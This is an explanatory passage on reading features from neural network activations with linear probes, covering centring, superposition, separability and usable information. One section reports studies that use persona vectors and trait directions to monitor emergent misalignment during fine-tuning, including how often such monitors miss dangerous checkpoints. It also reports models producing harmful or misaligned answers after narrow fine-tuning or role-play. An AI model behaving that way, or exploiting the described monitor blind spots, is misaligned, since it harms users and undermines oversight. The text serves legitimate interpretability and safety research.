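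With cosines, subtracting a mean can also change the order of the texts. A second text with a cat value of 1 and no happiness has the activation (1, 0), whose cosine with the cat direction is 1. The first text has twice the cat value but a cosine of only 0.96, because it is also happy. After subtracting μ, the first text becomes (1.8, 0.4), with a cosine of 0.98, and the second becomes (0.2, −0.4), with a cosine of 0.45. Yao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every activation can change ordinary cosines, but not cosines computed after centring.

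The average that is subtracted determines what a projection of zero means. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, measured 171 emotions in six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, using short stories that each depict one emotion. The method subtracts the average over all the stories, so an emotion's vector describes how its stories differ from other emotional stories rather than from neutral text. It also removes the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to account for half of that variation. Hollowell suggests that these directions probably encode things like word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure this.

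A bias is a constant added after the dot product, giving f · v + c. Subtracting a mean μ from the activation has the same effect as adding a bias of −μ · v. A trained probe can learn its bias from data, which helps when a layer adds some fixed vector to every activation regardless of the text. If the layer added (0.4, 0), the example activation would become (3, 0.8) and the cat probe would give 2.4. A bias of −0.4 would restore the correct reading of 2. Because a bias can shift the zero point anywhere, a positive reading doesn't by itself mean that a feature is present. Deciding whether it is present requires a threshold, which is part of the question of separability.

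### Which tokens count

A text of 500 tokens has 500 activation vectors at every layer, so the researcher must also choose a position or average over several. Averaging the activations and then taking the dot product with a fixed vector gives the same result as averaging the separate readings. But the average hides how the readings vary across tokens. Four tokens with cat readings of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four tokens with readings of 2 each.

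Karny and colleagues read only the last token of the user's prompt. They argue that an average over the conversation would weight its parts differently from the way the model processes them. Reading there also lets their display update before the model starts its reply. Hollowell instead averaged over each story's tokens from the 50th onward. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used both the last prompt token, for the context before generation, and the average over the generated tokens, for the explanation as the model expressed it, in the same experiment.

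A reading taken at the last prompt token can't reflect the reply, because the model hasn't written it yet. A reading averaged over the reply partly reflects words the model has already produced, so a high sycophancy reading there may add nothing to what anyone could see by reading the text.

### Interference

The cat reading of 2.6 is too high because the activation contains happy as well as cat. Writing the activation as a sum makes the error visible:

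f · a_cat = 2 (a_cat · a_cat) + 1 (a_happy · a_cat) = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6

The extra 0.6 is interference, the error in one feature's reading that comes from other features that are present. The error in the happy reading is larger. That reading is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and more than half of it comes from cat. Interference can also reverse a comparison between two texts. A text with a cat value of 2 and no happiness has a happy reading of 1.2, which is higher than the happy reading of 1 for a text with a happy value of 1 and no cats.

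If feature i has the probe vector bᵢ, its reading is the sum of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ) over all features j. The term for j = i should be close to the true value zᵢ, and the other terms are interference. Garg and colleagues call the interference positive when it raises a reading and negative when it lowers one.

The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) from the previous section avoid this error and return exactly 2 and 1. But in two dimensions, probes can separate only two features without this error. Suppose the layer also represents whether the text is about money, with the representation vector (0, 1), and the text has a money value of 1. The activation becomes (2.6, 1.8), and the cat probe now gives 2.6 − 1.35 = 1.25 instead of 2. To ignore both other features, a cat probe would have to be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The only such vector in the plane is (0, 0), which returns 0 for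 every activation.

In higher dimensions, too, no set of probe vectors can eliminate all interference when there are more features than dimensions. Superposition is therefore useful only if the interference stays small, which is possible because a typical text contains few of the features a network might track. A recipe doesn't mention Othello or French grammar, so those features have values of zero and contribute no interference, however much their vectors overlap with the others.

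### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions, d, a layer needs for every feature to be readable. They assume that there are m possible features, each with a value between −1 and 1, and that at most k of them are non-zero in any one text.

The answer is smallest if the reading method can be nonlinear. Their Theorem 1, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing, says that a number of dimensions proportional to

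k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every value exactly. The recovery method considers all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, and picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The previous section described three features with the representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where no linear probe could read the third feature reliably. Suppose the activation is (1, 1). The third feature alone, with a value of 1, would produce it, and so would the first two together, with values of 1 each. The sums are 1 and 2, so the method correctly picks the third feature. But this is a search among alternatives, and a neuron can't carry it out with a single dot product.

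Linear readouts need more room. By Theorem 2, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to keep every reading within a fixed error ε. Theorem 3 shows that this is close to the best possible, because the number must be at least proportional to

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

The main effect of reading features linearly is therefore that the required layer size grows with k² instead of k. With a million possible features and eight present at a time, the nonlinear formula gives 94 and the formula in Theorem 2 gives 884, ignoring constant factors. With sixteen present, they give 177 and about 3,540. These are not estimates for a real layer, since the constants could be large, but they show how much faster the linear requirement grows. The total number of features matters much less, because going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles log m. This is why a layer can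 in principle hold exponentially many features for its size.

If up to k features can each interfere with a reading, each must contribute no more than about ε/k. The number of dimensions needed to keep every overlap in a large set of vectors below a given limit grows roughly as 1 divided by the square of that limit. With a limit of ε/k, it therefore grows with the square of k, roughly as k²/ε².

To prove that no other arrangement avoids this, Garg and colleagues consider the table of all dot products between probe vectors and representation vectors. Its diagonal values are near 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. A result from graph theory then shows that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it this strongly.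 At least k of these must shift the reading in the same direction, so the reading for a text that contains those k features is off by more than ε.

Theorem 12 shows that yes-or-no features need at least as many dimensions, up to a constant factor, even though their readings only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The proof is similar, except that the accumulated interference now lifts the reading of an absent feature above the threshold. The bound still holds if the readout adds a bias and a step such as ReLU, because these steps never reverse the order of two readings.

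### A million random directions

The proof of Theorem 2 uses random vectors. As a realistic example, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a million features. Each feature gets a vector with 4,096 entries, each set by a coin toss to +1/64 for heads or −1/64 for tails. Since 64 is the square root of 4,096, every vector has a length of exactly 1, and the same vector can be used both to represent its feature and to read it.

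The dot product of two such vectors is the average of 4,096 random signs, which tends to be close to zero. A standard inequality says that the chance of its size exceeding some limit μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting this to 1% and solving for μ gives

μ² = 2 (2 log m + log 100) / d = 2 × (27.6 + 4.6) / 4,096 ≈ 0.0157

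so μ is about 0.125. With a probability of at least 99%, all half a trillion pairs have cosines between roughly −0.125 and 0.125, which means that every pair is within about 7 degrees of a right angle.

This separation gives only a weak guarantee. Garg and colleagues bound the interference by k × μ, which with eight active features is 8 × 0.125 = 1. An absent feature could then read 1, the same as a fully present one. The bound keeps the error below 0.5 only when three or fewer features are active. Keeping it below 0.5 with eight would require about 16,500 dimensions by the same formula.

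Interference is usually far smaller than in the worst case. The cosine between two random vectors is typically around 1/64, or 0.016, and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the contributions of several features partly cancel. Eight features with values of 1 produce a typical interference of √8/64 ≈ 0.04. For a given text, even the largest error among the million features would usually be only about 0.2. The worst case requires eight features that all happen to point partly in the direction of a ninth.

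The typical figure assumes that which features appear together in a text is unrelated to the angles between their vectors. This may be false in a trained network, since features with related meanings often occur together and may also have related directions. If eight present features each had a cosine of 0.1 with an absent one, the absent feature would get a reading of 0.8. The calculation therefore shows that superposition on this scale is possible, but it doesn't show how accurate readings are in any actual model. Garg and colleagues also point out that the next layer has far fewer neurons than there are features, so it can't simply read out every feature at once, and its neurons probably do something more complicated.

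### Where the projection has exact units

At the last layer of a language model, one kind of projection needs no assumptions about hidden features. It is the one behind Park and colleagues' "queen" and "king" example, in which the final vector's dot product with the difference between two tokens' output vectors equals the log-odds between the tokens:

log [P(y) / P(w)] = f · (γ_y − γ_w)

The equation is exact because every token's probability is exp(f · γ) divided by the same Z, which cancels in the ratio. Z is the sum of exp(f · γ) over the whole vocabulary.

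Suppose the example activation (2.6, 0.8) is the final vector of a model with only three tokens: "kitten" with the output vector (1, 0.25), "puppy" with (0, 1) and "the" with (1, 1). The dot products are 2.8, 0.8 and 3.4, which give probabilities of about 33.8%, 4.6% and 61.6%. The difference between the vectors for "kitten" and "puppy" is (1, −0.75), and the activation's dot product with it is 2. So "kitten" should be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "puppy", which matches the probabilities above up to rounding. Removing "the" from the vocabulary would raise both probabilities but leave their ratio unchanged.

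Here a reading of 0 means that the two tokens are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The reading equals the log-odds only if the vector keeps its original length. Scaling (1, −0.75) to length 1 changes the reading to 1.6, and using the cosine changes it to 0.59. The probability of a single token depends on Z, and therefore on every other token, so it is not a projection.

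The result is exact, but it covers only a pair of tokens. A model that gives "kitten" a higher probability than "puppy" is not necessarily processing a text about cats. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) connects token probabilities to concepts by assuming that a well-trained model has learned the correct log-odds for a concept in every context that doesn't already determine the concept's value. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the concept must have a linear representation, though it notes that the assumption may be restrictive.

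Using the output vectors at earlier layers gives numbers without the same guarantee. Hollowell projected each emotion vector onto Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, layer by layer, and checked where the emotion's own word ranked. In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, the typical emotion word was among the top 10,000 from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it started near chance and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46. The output vectors are therefore a poor tool for reading the emotion directions in the first half of these larger models, even though the projections can still be calculated.

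### Comparing readings

Away from the output, a reading has no natural unit, and whether two readings can be compared depends on what stays fixed between them.

Differences between readings from the same model, layer, direction and token rule are reliable as long as the interference is similar. With the representation vector for happy, the example text's reading is 2.2 when its happy value is 1. If its happy value were 3 and its cat value stayed at 2, the reading would be 4.2. Both readings are 1.2 too high, so the difference of 2 is correct. Comparing the same text with one about dogs or tax law is riskier, because the interference could be entirely different.

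Representation vectors can change between layers. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers often reuse a direction from one layer in another because both layers have the same number of dimensions. Suppose a later layer keeps the cat and happy features but makes both representation vectors twice as long. The cat reading doubles to 5.2, although the text is no more about cats. If the later layer instead rotates everything by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (−0.8, 2.6), and projecting it onto the old cat direction gives −0.8. Cosines solve the scaling problem because they don't change when all activations grow by the same factor, but they bring back the drawbacks described earlier. Estimating the direction again at the new layer solves the rotation problem.

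In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that the lengths of average activations varied roughly 80-fold across the models they studied. A change of 5 could be large in one model and negligible in another, so they divided each change by the length of the model's original average activation. This puts the changes on a common scale, but the same percentage change can still affect behaviour differently in different models.

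The pattern formed by many directions may carry over from one model to another better than individual readings do. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one Gemma 2 model to another using four fifths of the 171 emotions, then applied it to the rest. For a typical held-out emotion, the mapped vector was closer to that emotion's own vector in the second model than to any of the other 170. But all six models belong to one family, and the test used the same stories in each, so it doesn't show that the maps would work between models from different companies.

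### Tracking a model's character

Persona vectors are one of the main practical uses of these readings. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed them in 2025 to monitor and control character traits in language models. A persona vector is the direction for a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers find it by contrasting responses that express the trait with responses that don't, and can then project new activations onto it to see whether the trait is getting stronger.

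Karny and colleagues tested how closely such a reading follows a known level of a trait. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write system prompts (standing instructions for a chatbot) that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 10, with ten prompts per level. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 20 questions under each prompt and computed the coefficient at the last prompt token. For all six traits, a straight line relating the readings to the intended levels accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people also rated a sample of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average.

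This is strong evidence that the readings follow the instructions in the prompts, but weaker evidence that they follow the chatbot's behavior, because the model had just read a description of the trait and had not yet answered. Karny and colleagues also picked the layer with the highest R² on these same prompts, so the fit may look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test, in which nobody told the model to have the trait. They studied emergent misalignment, where training a model further on narrow material, such as code with deliberate security holes, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and repeatedly saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. GPT-4o judged each checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions, and the researchers labelled the checkpoint dangerous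 if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned.

For one monitor, they rebuilt Chen and colleagues' persona vector for evil in each model and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the average activation along it. For another, they made seven new directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence, and measured the movement along each. They fitted a formula on four training datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of those checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

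| Readings used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector for evil | 8 of 217 (3.7%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| Seven trait directions | 4 of 217 (1.8%) | 5 of 251 (2.0%) |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | Not compared here |
| Length of the overall change, ignoring direction | 52 of 217 (24.0%) | 5 of 251 (2.0%) |

The single persona vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Other ways of fitting the formula cut its false alarms to 8.4% but missed about 15% of dangerous checkpoints. Seven numbers carry more information than one, and the comparison comes from the developers of the seven-direction monitor. But seven random directions gave poor results, which shows that the choice of directions also matters.

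A single reading can still be misleading. Two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA had moved about the same distance along the main direction of change, a weighted combination of the seven traits, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The seven readings taken together did distinguish them. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven as a joint set of coordinates rather than as separate measurements of honesty, sycophancy and so on. The trait directions overlap considerably, so moving along one also changes the readings on others, as with cat and happy.

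They also fine-tuned the models on prompts about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or harmless advice. In LLaMA, the harmless version moved the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous version. Yet the models trained on harmless advice gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on dangerous advice. A large movement in the readings is therefore a reason to test a model's behaviour, but it can't replace the test.

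The monitor's "predictions" are mostly detections of a change that has already happened. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor is still useful because it takes much less compute than repeatedly judging a model's answers, but it needs recalibrating for new models. The best version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and 16.4% of them after refitting on that model's own data.

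Readings can also change within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation when it behaved as its usual assistant and subtracted the average over hundreds of role-played characters, such as ghosts and pirates. They then projected the average activation of each reply onto this difference. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the reading stayed in the assistant's range for coding and writing help, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

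This looks like a gradual drift in character, though the user's latest message explains much of it. From the content of that message alone, Lu and colleagues could account for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the reading changed from the previous reply.

To test whether a low reading predicts harmful behaviour, the researchers set up 2,750 opening exchanges with different characters and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The reading from the opening exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers at a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so a linear fit would explain roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the reading was less informative. For example, angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons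 gave more harmful answers.

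## Separability and whether a property can be distinguished

The assistant axis gave similar readings for angels and demons, but it is only one direction. Another direction might separate the two, or a curved boundary might separate them even if no flat one can. It is also possible that the activations at that layer contain nothing that distinguishes them. We can't tell which of these is true from the similar readings alone.

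### Linear separability and margin

Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some direction w and threshold c give w · x > c for every activation x in one set and w · x < c for every activation x in the other. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) instead defines linear separability as the convex hulls of the two sets not intersecting, which is equivalent for finite sets. In two dimensions, a convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

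Suppose two texts with some property have the activations (3, 4) and (4, 1), and two texts without it have (1, 1) and (0, 2). Their projections onto the unit vector (0.8, 0.6) are 4.8 and 3.8 for the texts with the property, and 1.4 and 1.2 for the texts without it. Any threshold between 1.4 and 3.8 separates the two groups.

The margin is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest activation. With a threshold of 2, the margin is 0.6, because the nearest reading is 1.4. Moving the threshold to 2.6, halfway across the gap, raises the margin to 1.2. Using the direction (3, 1), scaled to length 1, raises it further. Both texts with the property then have a reading of 4.11, and the nearer of the other two has a reading of 1.26, so a threshold halfway between them gives a margin of 1.42. This is the largest margin possible for any direction, because the margin can't exceed half the distance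 between the two convex hulls, and the hulls are 2.85 apart.

A wider margin lets new activations differ more from the old ones before they land on the wrong side. But the margin doubles if all the activations double, and stretching one coordinate can change which direction has the widest margin. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that separability itself is unaffected by any injective affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant without sending two different points to the same place. So neither these rescalings nor the changes of coordinates that altered cosines can make a separable property inseparable, or an inseparable one separable.

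### When the classes overlap

A single mislabelled text can destroy separability, and in practice the readings with and without a property usually overlap. A graded measure is the distance between the two average readings, in standard deviations:

δ = (mean with the property − mean without it) / standard deviation

Suppose a happiness probe's readings average 2 on happy texts and 1 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Then δ, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, is 2. If the readings follow normal distributions and the two groups are equally common, the best threshold is 1.5, which is one standard deviation from each mean and classifies about 84% of the texts correctly. In general, the accuracy at the best threshold is Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

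Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of texts with the property that the reader catches against the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random text with the property has a higher reading than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability as its definition of the area. The difference between two such readings averages δ standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2 times that of one reading, because the variances of independent quantities add. The area is therefore Φ(δ/√2), which for δ = 2 is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92.

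| δ | Accuracy at the best threshold | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

The area doesn't depend on how common the property is. This makes it convenient for comparisons, but it can also make a probe look more useful than it is. Suppose 100 texts out of 10,000 are happy. With δ = 2 and the same threshold of 1.5, the probe flags 84 of them but also about 1,570 of the others, so only 5% of the flagged texts are happy even though the area is still 0.92.

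Normal distributions extend indefinitely in both directions, so two of them always overlap, even when a sample from them is perfectly separable. At δ = 6, the threshold misclassifies about one text in 740. A sample of 100 texts would usually show no errors along this direction, but a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly show some. Linear separability is therefore a property of a particular set of activations, and adding texts to the set can remove it but can't create it.

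### Why no single neuron need reveal a property

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose activations vary independently, and each neuron's average activation is 0.3 standard deviations higher when a property is present. For any single neuron, the histograms of activations with and without the property are almost identical, and the best threshold for distinguishing the two cases has an accuracy of 56%.

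Adding the 100 activations amounts to projecting onto the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In units of one neuron's standard deviation, the means of the sum differ by 100 × 0.3 = 30. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. So δ is 30/10 = 3 and the accuracy is 93%. Switching off one neuron doesn't reveal the property either, since the other 99 still give δ = 2.98 and an accuracy of 93%.

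When the neurons are independent, the best direction weights each one by its own δ, and the combined value is

δ_best = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₀₀²)

The accuracy depends heavily on the neurons being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would be 33 instead of 10. The accuracy along the best direction would then be about 68%, and adding more neurons of the same kind would barely improve it.

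Correlations between neurons can also make a property easier to distinguish. Suppose neuron A has δ = 0.3, neuron B has the same average with and without the property, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Neuron B alone doesn't help, but subtracting 0.9 times its activation from A's removes most of the variation they share. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44 while the means still differ by 0.3, so δ rises to 0.69 and accuracy from 56% to 63%. A search for neurons that individually respond to the property would miss B. The next section covers how to estimate good weights from data.

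### Four situations

Whether a property can be read from activations depends on the probe as well as the activations. The table compares the best linear probe with the best probe of any kind, where "best" means the lowest average loss, such as cross-entropy, which most probes minimise.

| Situation | Best linear reader | Best reader of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions with and without the property | No better than a constant guess | No better than a constant guess |
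| Only nonlinearly readable | No better than a constant guess | Better than a constant guess, perhaps without errors |
| Partly linearly readable | Better than a constant guess, with some errors | At least as good as the linear reader |
| Linearly separable | No errors | No errors |

If the activations have the same distribution with and without the property, then no reader can tell the difference, however powerful it is. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used to motivate their work on probes. Let Y be the property, H the activation and R the output of a reader that sees only H. Then

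I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; H)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A yes-or-no property that is present half the time has 1 bit of uncertainty. If H has the same distribution whether or not the property is present, I(Y; H) is 0, so I(Y; R) must be 0 too.

This happens in language models that process text left to right, because the vector at one position can't depend on later tokens. The texts "The bank was closed" and "The bank was muddy" produce identical vectors up to and including "was". No reader of those vectors can determine which text is about a riverbank, although the vector at the last token may show it clearly. The inequality applies only to a reader with no other input, whereas a later layer can bring in information from other positions through attention.

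A complete loss of information at the last token of a text seems to be very unusual. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard language models almost surely give different prompts different last-token vectors. The proof assumes random initial weights, training by gradient descent, and smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two that coincided at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no coinciding vectors at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

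If every text has its own vector, a lookup table from vectors to texts could recover any property of the text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is correct in the sense of mutual information, but the original text also determines all its own properties, so the result shows very little about which properties the network has computed. Their recovery method reconstructs prompts exactly, but it uses the vectors at every position. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

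### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard the decoding is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear ones. They define the usable information in an activation X about a property Y as

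I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss a predictor in the family can reach without seeing the activation, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with it. The loss for one text is −log of the probability the predictor assigned to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 1 bit per text. If the best linear predictor reduces the average loss to 0.4 bits, the activations contain 0.6 bits of linearly usable information.

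This quantity is never negative, and it is zero for every family of predictors when the activation and the property are independent. It equals the mutual information if the family contains all possible predictors. For a continuous feature and a suitable family of linear predictors, it equals R² times the feature's variance, so the R² values that Karny and colleagues reported for trait readings measure much the same thing.

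Happiness is only partly readable from the probe with δ = 2. If happy texts make up half of the sample, the probe's readings contain about 0.49 bits of linearly usable information out of a possible 1. Reporting only whether each reading is above 1.5 keeps about 0.37 bits, because it no longer distinguishes a text just above the threshold from one far above it. A nonlinear reader of the same number could do no better than a linear one in this example. However, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but little that a linear predictor can use.

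Computation can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. For example, decrypting a message gives no new information to a reader with unlimited computing power, but it makes the message useful to an ordinary reader. Similarly, a neural network layer can make a property recoverable with a single dot product when it was previously only nonlinearly readable.

### Exclusive-or

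The simplest property that can only be read nonlinearly is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a layer represents each of two yes-or-no conditions as a coordinate that is either 1 or −1, so that its activations are the four points (±1, ±1), all equally common. The property is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The average activation is (0, 0) in both classes, so the difference in means is zero. No line separates them either. If one did, the two points with the property would satisfy

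w₁ − w₂ > c and −w₁ + w₂ > c

Adding the inequalities for the two points with the property gives 0 > 2c, so c would have to be negative. The two points without the property would satisfy w₁ + w₂ < c and −w₁ − w₂ < c, which add up to 0 < 2c, so c would also have to be positive. Geometrically, the convex hull of each class is a line segment, and the two segments cross at the origin, so no line can separate the classes.

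If we add a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, it is −1 at both points with the property and 1 at both points without it. The plane where this coordinate equals zero therefore separates the two pairs with a margin of 1. The linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, even though the first two coordinates already determine the third.

Two ReLU neurons can achieve this without multiplication by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). Both points with the property become (0, 0), while (1, 1) becomes (2, 0) and (−1, −1) becomes (0, 2). A threshold of 1 on the sum of their outputs then separates the classes.

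Exclusive-or also explains why the Othello probes in an earlier section were so much better at "mine" and "yours" than at black and white. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. In other words, it is black when "belongs to the player to move" and "black is to move" are both true or both false, which is the reverse of exclusive-or. A network that stores ownership and turn as directions therefore has enough information to determine the colour, but a linear probe can't compute the colour from those two directions across positions with different players to move.

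Linear probes also failed when Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested them on artificial data in which the classes formed interlocking spirals or concentric circles, although a smooth curve could separate the classes. A disc and a ring around it become linearly separable if the squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², is added as a coordinate.

### The equal-means theorem

In the exclusive-or example, the classes have the same mean activation, and no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *LEACE*. The mean activation is the same in every class if and only if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.

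The theorem requires that the activations have a finite mean and that every class have a probability above zero. The predictors are linear readouts with a bias. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

One half of the proof follows from convexity. For any linear predictor, replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase the average loss, because by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average prediction is at most the average of the losses. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then gives every text the same answer, so the original predictor was no better than some constant.

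For the other half, it is enough to consider cross-entropy. Suppose a property is present in a share p of the texts, and begin with the best constant predictor, which gives every text the probability p. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

−p(1 − p) × (mean with the property − mean without it)

If the means differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is not zero at the best constant predictor, so a small step in the direction of the difference in means lowers the loss. A constant can therefore be the best linear predictor only if the means are equal.

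Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can be more accurate than a constant guess even when the two means coincide. On the four exclusive-or points, predicting that the property is present whenever x₁ + x₂ < 1 is right three times out of four, while a constant guess is right only half the time. He and colleagues make a similar point about the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how readings rank rather than on a convex loss. For example, if four texts with a property have readings of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four texts without it all have readings of 0, both groups average 0. But a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly, and the area under the curve is 0.75.

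A standard probe would miss this threshold. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, so on these eight texts it would learn a weight of zero and give them all the same probability. The theorem therefore describes what the usual ways of training a probe can find, and these methods can occasionally miss a useful threshold.

Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to develop a method that removes a property by making the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. They used it to remove gender from representations of short biographies in BERT, a language model from 2018. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A nonlinear classifier might still recover gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can remove all information about a property without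 damaging other information, and point out that in the worst case the network could store the property in encrypted form.

### What a failed probe shows

If a linear probe can't separate two classes, the result applies only to the layer, dataset and type of probe tested. The network may still represent the property that distinguishes the classes.

A more flexible probe may succeed where a linear one fails, as with exclusive-or. But a flexible enough probe can memorise the training texts. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for estimates of usable information that tighten as the sample grows and are looser for more complex families of predictors. A small neural network that fails on 500 texts might have needed more of them, so even a nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence that the distributions are identical.

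The choice of dataset can hide a property that is easy to read within part of the data. Among the exclusive-or points whose second coordinate is 1, the property is present at (−1, 1) and absent at (1, 1), so the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. It also separates them among the points whose second coordinate is −1, but with the opposite sign, so the two patterns cancel over all four points.

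He and colleagues found a related problem in medical images. They studied chest X-ray representations that hospitals might share for detecting collapsed lungs. The images can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After they used the method from *LEACE* to equalise the mean representations of images with and without a tube, a probe trained on all the images did worse at detecting tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor who ran only the overall test would have wrongly concluded that the representations no longer revealed them.

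A successful separation shows that the information is linearly available for these texts at this layer. This can mean little when the layer has many dimensions and the sample is small, because a hyperplane may then separate even randomly assigned labels. A later section covers this problem.

### Separability and depth

Alain and Bengio provided the classic evidence that a linear probe can fail at one layer and do better at a later one. They trained a separate probe at each of several points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the same categories as the network, without letting the probes influence it. On validation images, the probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

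By the data-processing inequality, the later layers can't contain more information about the category than the pixels do. The network had converted that information into a form a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of its file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. They also found the steady improvement surprising, since training pushes only the last layer directly towards linear separability.

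Some of the improvement may come from the deeper probes having more numbers to work with. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the outputs of one filter across the image) into a single number, and ResNet-50 has 256 channels in its first blocks and 2,048 in its later ones. If they averaged the input in the same way, the probe there received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue. But the number of channels can't explain the whole trend, because the error also fell among blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 77% to 51% over six blocks with 1,024 each.

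Some of the gain doesn't require training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the first layers reduced the probe error from 8% to 2% while their weights were still random, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. Rising separability alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned something about the property.

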